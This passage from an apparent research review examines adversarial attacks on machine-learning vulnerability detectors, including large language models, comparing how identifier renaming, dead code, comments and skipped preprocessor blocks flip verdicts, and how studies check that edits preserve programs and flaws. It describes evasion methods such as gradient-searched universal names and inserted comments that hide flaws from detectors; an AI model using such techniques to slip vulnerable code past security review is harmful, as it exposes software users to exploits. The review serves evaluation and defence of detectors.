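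In one example, a function checks whether a buffer is empty. MHM renamed the function's parameter after an unrelated command handler, while ALERT renamed it after a queue. Both attacks changed one variable in the same two places, so they have the same identifier change rate and the same token change rate. A programmer would probably accept the queue name but question the handler name.

Yang and colleagues asked four people with at least four years of programming experience to rate edited versions of 100 C functions. Each function had at most 200 tokens, and all the attacks in the comparison had succeeded on it. Participants saw the original next to the edited version, with the changed variables highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning".

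ALERT's examples received an average rating of 3.95. MHM's average was far lower, though the paper gives it as 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results. When MHM was limited to ALERT's list of candidate names, its ratings rose almost to ALERT's level, so the list seems to account for most of the difference.

Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, judged ALERT much less favourably. They had GPT-4 rate over 50,000 successful examples from four renaming attacks, also from 1 to 5. GPT-4 judged how well each new name fitted its role in the program and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. ALERT averaged 1.94 over all tasks and between 1.40 and 1.79 on vulnerability detection, where MHM averaged at most 1.05.

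Both studies rank ALERT above MHM, but its names score close to "natural" in one and close to "clearly unnatural" in the other. The studies used different programs. Mu and colleagues used Java code for vulnerability detection and did not limit it to short functions. Longer functions have more names to replace, and one absurd name could lower the rating of the whole program. GPT-4 was also told that the second snippet was adversarial, which may have encouraged low scores.

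Mu and colleagues checked GPT-4's scores against those of six programmers, who gave exactly the same score in 87% of the vulnerability detection cases. That is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all of MHM's examples scored 1, which made exact agreement easy. On ALERT's examples, where scores had more room to differ, the exact match fell to 49%, although 90% of the scores were within one point. The programmers therefore broadly shared GPT-4's low rating of ALERT, so the gap between the two studies can't be explained simply by the difference between human and machine raters.

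Ratings of unedited code provide a baseline. Mu and colleagues trained a smaller model on GPT-4's ratings and used it to score 1,000 ordinary programs from the vulnerability detection data. The smaller model rated only 3.9% of them 2 or lower, so the low scores for adversarial examples seem to reflect something about the edits. But it rated 55% of them exactly 4, so an average of 3.95 on this scale might be close to normal for unedited code.

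Duan and colleagues ran a larger human study that covered structural edits as well as renames. Twelve raters, all with at least a master's degree in computer science and more than five years of programming experience, each judged 330 pairs of original and edited code. They scored each pair from 1 to 5 for naturalness in context and for similarity to the original. Strike's edits scored high on naturalness and about the same as the renaming attacks' edits on similarity, while CODA's edits scored lower on both. The study covered three tasks and five attacks, so only 90 of the 330 pairs came from vulnerability detection.

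The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.679, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is just above 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff suggests for tentative conclusions. The broad difference between CODA and the others is probably real, but small differences between attacks may not be.

In all three of these studies, the raters could compare the edited code with the original. A reviewer reading a new file has no original to consult, and may accept a name that would seem poor only beside the one it replaced. Jha and Reddy came closer to that situation by mixing original and edited snippets and asking three annotators to tell them apart. The annotators classified 72.1% of the snippets as original, but that figure includes snippets that were original, so it doesn't show what share of the edited ones were mistaken for originals.

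### Do the automatic measures predict what people notice?

Mu and colleagues also tested how well seven automatic measures match human ratings of renamed code. For each measure they calculated three standard correlation coefficients, whose averages were:

- 0.44 for the cosine similarity of embeddings;
- −0.44 for character edit distance (negative because larger edits got lower ratings);
- −0.30 for the token change rate;
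- −0.21 for the identifier change rate;
- 0.04 for CodeBLEU.

CodeBERTScore, which also compares embeddings, did as well as cosine similarity. A measure of how predictable the code is did no better than CodeBLEU. The model that Mu and colleagues trained on GPT-4's ratings reached 0.68, but its training examples came from the same attacks, which gave it an advantage.

CodeBLEU's poor result is understandable because all the examples were renames. If the tree and data-flow comparisons ignored names, half of the score hardly varied. The other half depends on how many tokens changed and where, and is the same whether the new name is sensible or absurd. CodeBLEU might do better on a mixture of renames and structural edits, which this experiment didn't include.

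Even the best of the simple measures leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained, because a short edit can make a name meaningless or misleading. In one of Mu and colleagues' examples, an attack changed two letters in a method's name and turned an English word into a meaningless one. It also gave a copying method a name that suggested it created something, which conflicted with a call inside the method. GPT-4 rated the edited program 2 out of 5. In the toy function, renaming `buf` to `age` has the same character distance, token distance and CodeBLEU score as renaming it to `tmp`, but `age` will confuse a reader because the variable has 16 characters and goes into a function that saves names.

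Added code can also be conspicuous because it has no apparent purpose. The line `int unused = 0;` is ordinary C, but many compilers can warn that the variable is never used, and a reviewer may ask what it is for. *HogVul* similarly describes DIP's insertions, which scored up to 0.99 on CodeBLEU, as poorly concealed and unrelated to the surrounding logic.

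## How do researchers check that the program and its flaw are unchanged?

The size of an edit does not reliably show whether the flaw survives it. In the toy function, the repair `if (len > 16) return;` adds only eight tokens and removes the overflow, while the Tigress-style split doubles the number of lines and keeps it. Even a one-character edit, from `buf[16]` to `buf[96]`, removes the flaw if no caller passes a `len` above 64.

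The repair also shows why researchers have to check both that the program still does its job and that the flaw is still there. For names of up to 16 characters, the repaired function does exactly what the original did. For longer names, the C standard doesn't define what the original does, so a compiler writer would accept the repaired version as a legitimate replacement. Checking only that the program behaves the same could therefore miss the fact that the flaw is gone.

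### Why no program can check every edit

No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave identically. If one could, it could also decide whether any program P ever stops. It would compare a program that runs P, ignores its output and then prints "done" with a program that prints "done" straight away. These two behave identically exactly when P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every P whether it stops.

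This rules out a method that works for every pair of programs, but not a proof about one particular pair or one narrow kind of edit. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes a checker for programs that people assemble from visual blocks. A separate optimiser proposes rewrites, and the checker accepts only those that meet its conditions for preserving behaviour, so nobody has to trust the optimiser. The checker accepted at least one rewrite in 283 of 300 projects. Such conditions are much harder to check in C, where a pointer can let distant code change a variable, so studies of vulnerability detectors rely on partial evidence.

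### What each kind of evidence can miss

Researchers use six common kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column gives an edit to the toy function that should fail the check but could pass it.

| Evidence | What it establishes | A bad edit that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | It obeys the grammar of the language | Renaming `buf` in only two of its three places |
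| The code compiles | Names and types also fit together | The repair, `if (len > 16) return;` |
| The edit obeys preserving rules | Behaviour is the same for every input, if the rules and the tool are correct | Changing `for` to `while` when the loop contains a `continue`, which would then skip `i++` |
| The program passes its tests | Behaviour is the same for the tested inputs | The repair, if no test uses a name longer than 16 characters |
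| The same fault occurs when the program runs | At least one bad input still triggers the flaw | Changing `store(buf, len)` to `store(buf, 16)`, which keeps the overflow but stores short names wrongly |
| An expert confirms the flaw | The flaw is visible to someone who knows what to look for | Any slip that the expert overlooks |

The order is only rough. Rules cover every input, but the tool that applies them may make mistakes. Tests can catch some of these mistakes because they run the code the tool produced, though only on a few inputs. An expert can recognise a flaw that nobody knows how to trigger, but may miss a misspelt name that a compiler would reject.

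### Functions without their programs

Most datasets consist of single functions cut out of larger projects, which makes even the second check difficult. The toy function calls `store`, which is defined elsewhere. To compile it properly, a researcher needs at least a declaration of `store`. To run it, they need `store` itself, a caller and a name longer than 16 characters. Real functions also depend on their project's types, macros and header files.

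Sun and colleagues worked around this with Tree-sitter, a parser that continues after errors. Missing context already causes errors in many of the original functions, so an edit passed if it did not increase the number of errors. About 99.5% of edits passed, and about 98% of renames. They say they applied this check to all 5,000 functions, but their tabulated pass rates cover only the functions that each of three detectors had caught.

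They then tested compilation on a smaller set. They took 2,000 vulnerable functions that compile with six standard header files and kept the 1,434 that CodeAstra, one of the detectors, had caught. Every version with an added comment, preprocessor text or unreachable branch still compiled. Of the renamed versions, 1,303 (90.9%) compiled. The other 131 failed because of clashes with names from the standard headers, such as `size_t` and `printf`.

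Those clashes show how rules can fail. Sun and colleagues had also checked every rename against a set of rules, including one against conflicts with existing names, and in their tables every rename passed. The check evidently did not cover the headers.

Compiling in this test also doesn't mean that the code ran. Sun and colleagues used a compiler mode that checks the code without building a program, and they switched off the warning about undeclared functions. Both the toy function and its repaired version would pass even if `store` were not declared or defined anywhere.

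*NatGVD* (2025), which presents an attack on graph-based detectors, reports that every edited file from the Devign dataset compiled. This is surprising because Devign also consists of single functions, and the result may depend on how the researchers supplied the missing declarations. Two of the researchers also compared 100 files with their edited versions and judged every pair equivalent. If more than about 3% of the edits had changed a program's behaviour, a random sample of 100 would have had at least a 95% chance of including one, but the two researchers would still have had to notice it. The experts who checked the ZigZag programs had the narrower task of looking for particular vulnerable lines.

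### Running the edited code

Duan and colleagues went further in their study of Strike, setting rules for each kind of edit and then applying an execution test. An inserted statement, for example, must not call a function, jump elsewhere in the code or assign a value to an existing variable. A reordering must keep every original statement and must not move the use of a value ahead of the statement that sets it. Each edited program passed, failed or, if the check was inconclusive, remained unverified.

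| Kind of edit | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Inserting dead code | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Reordering statements | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Replacing control structures | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |

Duan and colleagues give percentages but not the number of samples behind them. Only edits that pass the check count towards Strike's success rate, so an unverified edit counts as a failed attack even if it left the program and its flaw unchanged. This affects edits to control structures most, because it is hard to confirm automatically that a rewritten loop behaves like the original.

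Duan and colleagues ran the execution test on the Juliet suite, whose C programs are complete enough to run. They put each edited function back into its source file without changing anything else. They then compiled the original and edited programs with a sanitizer, a tool that reports faults such as buffer overflows as they happen, and compared the results of running them. They ran each original test case three times and kept only those that gave the same clear result each time. A vulnerable program passed if the edited version produced the same category of fault as the original. A program without a vulnerability passed if the edited version finished normally with the same output.

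About 88% of the eligible programs gave a reliable result, for instance 1,538 of 1,742 in the tests against CodeBERT. Of the programs with a reliable result, between 98.4% and 98.8% kept the original result, depending on the detector. This is the strongest evidence in any of these attack studies, but the same category of fault could come from a different line, and the test does not compare the rest of a vulnerable program's behaviour.

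The test also makes it more important to resolve the puzzle about this study's data, because nobody could put Devign functions back into Juliet source files. The figures would be more convincing if Duan and colleagues explained why their dataset sizes match Devign's.

Another approach is to build the whole project. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) attacks detectors by adding comments, which a compiler discards, so the edits almost certainly preserve the program. It is less certain that the flaw exists in the first place, because a language model writes each vulnerable function from a description of what it should do, and the label does not come from a known bug report. The intended flaw is a null-pointer dereference, in which a program follows a pointer that points to nothing and usually crashes.

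Wu and Nita-Rotaru started with 184 coding tasks based on real bug fixes. For 39 of them, the model never produced a version that built. The code also had to pass the project's tests where there were any. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then judged the remaining 145 functions and rejected 17 as broken or not vulnerable. Three later exclusions left 125. Wu and Nita-Rotaru warn that passing the tests shows that the code is compatible, not that the tests cover it, because projects often accept code that their tests never run.

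The model judge is the weakest part of this process. When Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini as a detector, it flagged 54.4% of 500 sound functions as vulnerable. Confirming one named type of flaw is probably easier than searching for any flaw. It is also reassuring that in about 42% of the accepted functions, the fault was in the same place as in the original bug. An input that made each program crash would have been better evidence that the flaw remained.

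### Audits of published tools

Many studies reuse transformations from earlier work and assume that they don't change what a program does. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) tested that assumption in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*. They found 28 publications with 94 different transformations and selected 39 that were available for C, from four of the publications. They applied each one to functions from Devign and checked up to 20 results by hand. Of the 39 transformations, 23 changed what a program does.

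Some of the errors came from unusual code. One tool's renaming did not account for assembly instructions inside a C function. Another transformation moved the declaration of a loop counter into the first of two loops. A compiler would have caught this error, because the second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed.

A single bad result was enough to reject a transformation, even if its other results were fine, so the count does not mean that 59% of all edits in the literature are invalid. Some of the tools were also designed for other purposes, such as disguising who wrote a program, and for whole files rather than single functions. But 20 correct results are weak evidence that a transformation is safe, because one that goes wrong 10% of the time would produce 20 correct results out of 20 about 12% of the time.

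Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whole applications in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*. They ran two existing tools on 40 JavaScript applications, which had 10,062 tests in total. The original programs passed all the tests. For each application, the researchers also had an input that triggered a known flaw.

| How the code was rewritten | Tests passed | Known flaws that still triggered |
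|---|---|---|
| JS-Obfuscator, a conventional obfuscator | 88.46% | 37 of 40 |
| FPA, which uses a language model to add misleading code | 68.52% | 33 of 40 |

FPA did more damage to the programs than JS-Obfuscator, although it increased their size by only 0.28% while JS-Obfuscator made them 2.63 times as large. Some of FPA's additions used variables that did not exist or had no value yet. The edited programs ran slightly faster than the originals, partly because some crashed early. Code that a language model rewrote freely did somewhat better than FPA's, passing 79.13% of the tests.

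Tian and colleagues compared these tools, including an adapted version of FPA, with their own tool, which passed every test and preserved all 40 flaws. They also report that, on 20,000 further inputs, the programs edited by JS-Obfuscator and FPA disagreed with the originals 91.70% and 83.74% of the time. This looks wrong because those programs passed most of their tests, which seems unlikely if they differed from the originals so often. The figures may be rates of agreement.

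Newer tools try to catch faulty transformations before anyone uses them. *Auto-SPT* (2025) has a language model write the transformations, then runs unit tests on 1,000 programs to estimate how often each one is correct. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) is stricter and discards any transformation that changes the behaviour of even one validation program. But unit tests mostly cover ordinary use, so a transformation that repairs a flaw could pass them all.

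### How invalid edits inflate success rates

A study normally gives an edited function the same label as the original, so if the edit has repaired the flaw, the study counts the detector's correct answer of "not vulnerable" as a successful attack. An edit that breaks the program also inflates the attack success rate, because the detector may have made a mistake, but an attacker has no use for code that doesn't compile.

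Suppose a detector catches 80 flawed functions and edits change its verdict on 40 of them, for a reported success rate of 50%. If 10 of those 40 edits fixed the flaw or broke the program, the true success rate is 30/80, or 37.5%.

To make this correction, a researcher needs to know what share of the successful edits were valid, which can be much lower than the share for all edits. Suppose 5 of 100 edits repair the flaw. A good detector may correctly change its verdict to "safe" for all 5 repairs and wrongly do so for only 5 of the other 95 edits. Then 95% of all the edits are valid, but only half of the apparent successes are. A search makes this worse because it keeps trying edits until the verdict changes, and a repair should change the verdict.

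Duan and colleagues ran the programs and counted only the attacks that kept the original runtime result, which lowered the success rate by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The drop was small partly because nearly every attack had succeeded. Sun and colleagues count renames that fail to compile as failed attacks. But they checked their full set of functions only with a parser, so some invalid renames may still be counted as successes.

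Invalid edits cause the most trouble in a search for the smallest successful edit. Repairs are often a single short line, so a search that doesn't exclude them may find the repair before any edit that fools the detector. Researchers would then be measuring the size of the patch. This is most likely with a good detector, because it still flags the code after other small edits but correctly stops flagging it after the repair.

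## How often does renaming a few identifiers change the verdict?

Renaming is easy to automate, and researchers have tested it on vulnerability detectors more than any other small edit. Published success rates range from 0.14% to 99.89%, depending on the code, the detector and the method of choosing new names.

### Four renaming attacks on accurate detectors

Du and colleagues attacked the pre-trained models CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. They fine-tuned each model on 13,041 programs from the OWASP Benchmark, a suite of Java programs for testing vulnerability scanners, and tested it on another 4,000. CodeBERT classified 98.70% of the test programs correctly, CodeGPT 97.45% and PLBART 99.52%. The attacks skipped programs without identifiers.

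Four of the five attacks only rename identifiers. MHM and WIR-Random draw candidate names at random, ACCENT favors names whose embeddings are close to the original's, and ALERT uses names that a language model predicts from the context. All four are searched edits, because even the two with random candidates use the detector's scores to decide which changes to keep.

| Attack | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART |
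|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.12% | 29.68% | 25.09% |
| ACCENT | 31.10% | 24.95% | 35.07% |
| WIR-Random | 18.17% | 13.11% | 22.23% |
| ALERT | 4.23% | 4.75% | 17.28% |

The fifth attack, StyleTransfer, restructures the code or adds to it, and succeeded between 9% and 26% of the time.

CodeBERT was almost perfect on the unedited programs, yet MHM changed more than half of its correct verdicts. ALERT did badly even though it queried CodeBERT the most, with an average of 2,719 queries per program, compared with 1,877 for MHM and 276 for WIR-Random. Verdicts were generally easier to change for programs with more identifiers.

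These rates count both flawed programs that the detector now passes and sound programs that it now flags, so the 57% doesn't mean that MHM hid 57% of the flaws.

### One name or three

The attacks in that table could rename any number of identifiers. Du and colleagues then allowed at most n identifiers to be renamed, with n set to 1 or 3, and only identifiers that occur in one kind of statement. Renaming every occurrence of one identifier counts as one rename.

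They ran this experiment on CodeBERT with two of the attacks.

| Where the identifiers occur | Programs | MHM, n = 1 | MHM, n = 3 | WIR-Random, n = 1 | WIR-Random, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if` statements | 2,773 | 12.38% | 21.07% | 2.33% | 5.47% |
| Method names and parameters | 4,000 | 11.16% | 19.81% | 2.36% | 5.70% |
| `for` statements | 398 | 10.98% | 18.40% | 2.97% | 5.64% |
| `return` statements | 2,659 | 10.60% | 10.60% | 2.49% | 2.49% |
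| `try` statements | 2,501 | 8.41% | 15.24% | 1.93% | 4.33% |
| `throw` statements | 2,337 | 7.37% | 7.37% | 1.58% | 1.58% |

One rename was enough for MHM to change the verdict on 7% to 12% of programs. For `return` and `throw`, allowing more renames made no difference, probably because these statements rarely contain more than one name that the attack can change. Elsewhere, allowing three renames instead of one multiplied MHM's success rate by about 1.7 or 1.8.

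MHM's unrestricted attack, which reached 57%, could both rename any number of identifiers and choose them from anywhere in the program, so its result should not be added as the next point on this curve. For some programs, renaming an identifier in a `return` statement may change the verdict even if no rename in an `if` statement does. With a free choice of identifier, a single rename may well be able to change the verdict for more than 12% of programs.

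The gap between the two attacks is another reason to treat these figures as lower bounds. Both draw names at random and had the same limit, but MHM succeeded five times as often with one rename in an `if` statement. MHM runs for up to 100 rounds with 30 candidate names in each, while WIR-Random goes through the identifiers only once. WIR-Random evidently missed many single renames that would have worked, and MHM may have missed some too.

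Du and colleagues suggest that names in `if` statements matter because programs usually validate their input there. This explanation is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it because the top three rows differ by at most 1.4 percentage points at n = 1 and cover different sets of programs.

### How many names did the successful attacks change?

Du and colleagues also report the share of identifiers that attacks renamed. For ALERT against CodeBERT it is 2.79%, and on the Java part of the Juliet suite it is 0.05%, or one identifier in 2,000. The 0.05% figure can't be the average for successful attacks, because each of those renames at least one identifier and no ordinary function has 2,000 of them. The formula is defined over adversarial examples, but the published figures make sense only if they also include failed attacks, counted as no change.

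If so, the successful edits were much larger than they look. ALERT flipped 4.23% of the OWASP programs. If all its counted changes were in those programs, it renamed about 2.79/4.23, or 66%, of their identifiers. The same calculation for PLBART gives 56%. These estimates are rough because the flipped programs may have had more identifiers than the rest. They do fit the one OWASP program that Du and colleagues discuss in detail, in which their own attack, BeamAttack, succeeded by changing six names.

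This also affects one of the study's main findings, that more effective attacks produce less natural code. MHM and WIR-Random changed more identifiers and tokens than ACCENT and ALERT, and their edits had lower embedding similarity and larger character distances. But if failures count as no change, an attack that succeeds more often will automatically have higher change rates. Only the embedding similarity and character distance, which failures don't pull towards zero, are independent evidence for the trade-off.

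*Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test by running the same search with different lists of candidate names. The targets were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, all trained to detect vulnerabilities in the Devign functions. A simple greedy search changed 69.4% of correct verdicts on average when the candidates were random strings, and 61.2% when they resembled the original names. More natural names seem to make the attack harder, but by much less than the difference between MHM and ALERT on OWASP would suggest.

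### One attack, 54% and 4%

Yang and colleagues reported that ALERT changed 53.62% of CodeBERT's correct verdicts and 76.95% of GraphCodeBERT's. Du and colleagues measured 4.23% for the same attack on CodeBERT.

The studies used very different data. Yang and colleagues tested 2,732 real C functions from Devign. CodeBERT classified only 63.76% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The OWASP programs are Java test cases, and CodeBERT classified nearly all of them correctly. After ALERT's edits, CodeBERT's accuracy would be roughly 30% on the Devign functions and 95% on OWASP, assuming that every correctly classified program had a name to change.

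Differences in how the two teams trained the model and ran the attack could also have contributed. Both teams also tried ALERT on CodeBERT in another task, recognising pairs of programs that do the same thing, using the same filtered dataset. Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 27.79%, and Du and colleagues 14.48%. These differences might therefore explain a factor of two, but the gap in vulnerability detection is nearly a factor of 13.

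A third team's results also suggest that the data matters most. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reran ALERT on the Devign functions and measured success rates of 62.35% against CodeBERT and 76.87% against GraphCodeBERT, close to the original results. On Juliet, where Du and colleagues say their models performed about as well as on OWASP, ALERT flipped only 0.14% of CodeBERT's correct verdicts. But the programming language, the origin of the code and the detector's accuracy all changed together, so we can't tell from these experiments which difference made renaming so much less effective.

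The ranking of the attacks changed too. ALERT beat MHM by 53.62% to 35.66% in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, but MHM beat ALERT by 57.12% to 4.23% on OWASP. The candidate names may explain much of the reversal, because Yang and colleagues restricted MHM to ALERT's natural names, while Du and colleagues let it use random ones.

### Fewer than two names on average

*XOXO* is mainly about misleading coding assistants, but Štorek and colleagues also tested their renaming attack, GCGS, on detectors trained on Devign. The detectors were about 62% accurate on unmodified code. GCGS tests single renames before combining them, which makes it more likely to find a small edit. The figures below are for CodeBERT, and "places" means occurrences of the renamed identifiers.

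| Attack | Success rate | Identifiers renamed | Places changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 62.35% | 3.01 | 25.42 |
| MHM | 56.48% | 2.74 | 20.54 |
| RNNS | 73.97% | 3.92 | 32.45 |
| WIR-Random | 64.82% | 2.64 | 21.99 |
| GCGS | 93.18% | 2.00 | 9.96 |

Across CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5+, GCGS succeeded 93% to 98% of the time and renamed an average of 1.84 identifiers in 9.65 places. The older attacks renamed more identifiers and succeeded less often, so their edits were probably larger than necessary for many programs. GCGS's average also includes programs whose verdicts the older attacks failed to change, and those programs probably needed larger edits.

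An average of 1.84 doesn't show directly how often one rename was enough, but Štorek and colleagues' results for a second version of GCGS come much closer. That version first used about 1,100 separate functions to learn which new names tend to work, which took roughly 1.7 million queries for CodeT5+. It then changed 99.89% of CodeT5+'s correct verdicts, renaming an average of 1.05 identifiers.

Successful edits against this detector renamed an average of 1.05 identifiers. Since each renamed at least one, at least 95% of them renamed exactly one, and a single rename was enough to overturn about 95% of the detector's correct verdicts. For CodeBERT the average was 1.49, so by the same argument a single rename overturned at least about half.

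These shares are far higher than the 7% to 12% that MHM achieved with one rename on OWASP. The attack was better, but the detectors were also much less accurate, and nobody has run this version of GCGS on the OWASP models. The results again count hidden flaws and false alarms together.

The number of places changed may also understate the work involved. GCGS can rename functions and class members as well as variables. If it renamed `store` in the toy function, a programmer would also have to change the definition of `store` and every other call to it, all outside the code the detector receives.

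Like ALERT, GCGS stops at its first success without checking whether fewer renames would also work, so its edit sizes are only upper bounds on the number of renames needed.

### Does the new name matter?

If almost any new name changed the verdict, a programmer could fool the detector by accident. Wen and colleagues included a random method that makes its choices without using the detector's scores. For each model, the table compares this method with the most successful of their seven searches. The models' accuracy on unmodified code was between 62% and 64%.

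| Detector | Random renaming | Best search |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 17.11% | 54.92% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 31.07% | 75.90% |
| CodeT5 | 53.73% | 77.01% |

Searching for new names fooled every model more often than random renaming did, but random renaming alone changed more than half of CodeT5's correct verdicts. Searching may do better partly because it makes more attempts. Against CodeBERT, random renaming used an average of 566 queries, while the best search used nearly 28,000.

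A rename can also shift many of a detector's scores at once without making it much worse at telling flawed code from sound code. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) describes small detectors trained on functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, with identifiers renamed only in the test functions. It evaluates them by PR-AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks flawed functions above sound ones and doesn't depend on a threshold.

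With a random split of training and test functions, renaming lowered one detector's PR-AUC from 0.638 to 0.550. When the detectors were trained on one project and tested on the other, renaming slightly improved the ranking, perhaps because it removed project-specific names. Results at a fixed threshold could change sharply even when the ranking changed more gradually, so adjusting the threshold δ might reverse some of the verdicts that flip after a rename.

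Experiments that combine renaming with other edits can't show how much of the effect comes from renaming. *Adversarial Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Python Source Code Vulnerability Detectors* (Farasat, Bouzid and Posegga, 2025) tested two Python detectors on 42 samples with cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another user's browser. The samples were changed by renaming along with several other edits, including splitting strings and adding calculations. One detector's recall (the share of flaws it caught) fell from 80.8% to 59.6%, and the other's from 91.3% to 40.3%.

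Even the size of the combined effect is uncertain, because the figures before and after the edits seem to come from different test sets. Accuracy and recall are the same on a set that contains only flawed code, and they are nearly the same after the edits. Before the edits, the first detector had an accuracy of 97.8% but a recall of 80.8%, so that set must have included code without flaws. Farasat and colleagues don't state how many of the 42 flaws each detector caught before the edits, which is needed to calculate an attack success rate.

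### One renamed identifier and a large language model

Sun and colleagues tested six large language models by renaming just one identifier per function. They chose the variable that the detector had linked to the flaw, or the most frequent local variable if the detector had named none. They counted a renaming as successful only if it hid a flaw from the detector, not if it caused a false alarm. Random names changed between 7% and 30% of correct verdicts, depending on the model.

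Sun and colleagues also searched for a single name that would fool a detector on many functions. They ran a gradient-based search on ten training functions, then replaced one identifier in every test function with the name it found. Some searches used the detector under attack, and others used a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The search needs access to a model's internal parameters, so they could not run it on the two OpenAI models.

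| Detector | Flaws caught before the edit | Success, name searched on another model | Success, name searched on this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 26.94% | 92.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.04% | 34.66% | 43.49% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 4.72% | 85.41% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | 1.31% | 16.27% |
| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 31.09% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 10.62% | – |

For some models, the success rate depended heavily on which model was used to search for the name. A name found using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model changed about a quarter of the 32-billion-parameter model's correct verdicts, while a name found using the larger model itself changed nearly all of them. On CodeAstra and StarCoder2, the name from the 14-billion-parameter model did worse than random names, which succeeded at least 7% of the time on every model.

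Every edit renamed one identifier, so these differences come from the choice of name and from the detector. The results may understate what one rename can do, because the same name had to work for every function. Searching separately for each function might find names that succeed more often.

Some gaps in the table are unreliable. Sun and colleagues repeated the search on three of the detectors with different sets of ten training functions. CodeAstra's success rate averaged 80.7%, with a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points, so its high sensitivity to the right name is clearly not due to chance. Llama's averaged 31.1%, slightly below the 34.66% for the borrowed name, so there is no good evidence that searching on Llama itself helped.

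StarCoder2 seems the hardest to fool, perhaps mainly because it flags nearly all code as vulnerable, rather than because it understands the code. It flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions, but the published false alarm rates cover only the other five models, so we don't know how often it also flags safe code.

Sun and colleagues' result for GPT-5-mini is more encouraging. The name that changed 92.60% of the larger Qwen model's verdicts changed only 13.4% of GPT-5-mini's. A more effective name may exist, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the same gradient search on GPT-5-mini to look for it. Even without an attack, the model raises too many false alarms to be a good gate.

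Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the searched names often look unnatural and that automatic style checks might catch them.

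## How often does adding a comment or code that never runs change the verdict?

Adding a comment or code that never runs counts as no change at all if size is measured by identifiers renamed or lines removed. But there is no limit to how much text someone can add. Any reviewer would wonder why an eight-line function had a hundred-line comment above it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

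Insertions are also less likely to change the program's behavior than a rename or a rewritten loop. The original code, including its flaw, is still there, so one only needs to check that the added text has no effect.

### What a compiler does with the added text

Each of these lines could go into the toy function without affecting it:

```c
/* copy the name */
#define MAX_USERS 32
if (0) { i = 0; }
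```

The compiler replaces each comment with a single space before parsing the code, so a comment can contain almost anything except the characters that end it.

The second goes to the preprocessor, which edits the text before compilation. It records that `MAX_USERS` stands for 32, and because nothing uses that name, no trace of the line remains. The preprocessor can also skip a whole block of lines if the block depends on a name that nobody has defined, but the compiler will include those lines if the build settings define the name.

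The third line is an unreachable branch, which goes further through compilation than the others. The compiler parses it and checks its names and types, then normally leaves it out of the finished program because its condition is always false. A misspelt variable would therefore stop this line from compiling, though it would be harmless in a comment.

The three lines add 0, 4 and 10 C tokens. The comment counts as 0, but a language model splits it into tokens like any other text. A detector that works from syntax trees may never receive the comment.

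### Dead code and the older detectors

Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, used a search to choose dead code to insert into the Devign functions. They compared this attack with two renaming attacks, ALERT and CARROT. CARROT picks new names at random. The figures below are for CodeBERT.

| Attack | Success rate | Tokens added or changed, average | Share of the function, average |
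|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 77.4% | 56 | 57% |
| ALERT | 53.6% | 136 | 13% |
| CARROT | 62.0% | 107 | 14% |

The dead code involved the fewest tokens but by far the largest share of the function, which can happen when functions vary a lot in length. Suppose one function has 50 tokens and another has 1,950. Adding 56 tokens to each makes them 112% and 3% longer, an average of 57%. Changing 13% of the tokens in each affects about 7 and 254 tokens, an average of 130. An insertion can stay the same length whatever the function, while a rename affects more tokens the more often the name occurs. Insertions are therefore a small share of long functions and a large share of short ones, such as the toy function, which has fewer than 56 tokens.

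Against GraphCodeBERT, dead code had a much smaller lead over ALERT. It succeeded 79.9% of the time, adding 62 tokens on average, while ALERT succeeded 76.9% of the time.

### Four insertions and six language models

The largest test of inert insertions on language models is the one by Sun and colleagues, whose renaming results appear in the previous section. They drew 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three public datasets, removed duplicates and left out functions longer than 4,096 tokens. Besides renaming one identifier, they tried four insertions on each function, one at a time:

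- a comment above the function;
- a block that the preprocessor skips;
- an unused macro, which is a definition like `MAX_USERS` above;
- an unreachable branch just before the closing brace.

As with the renames, they searched for one text per kind of edit and used it in every function. For the results below, they ran the search on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The table shows the share of correct "vulnerable" verdicts that changed to "benign". The last column shows the share changed by at least one of the five edits, one of which is the rename.

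| Detector | Comment | Skipped block | Unused macro | Unreachable branch | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91.53% | 98.84% | 85.81% | 63.15% | 99.38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.50% | 99.03% | 96.33% | 59.79% | 99.68% |
| CodeAstra | 78.60% | 42.59% | 75.48% | 72.12% | 95.00% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 4.00% | 0.18% | 86.83% | 1.58% | 87.72% |
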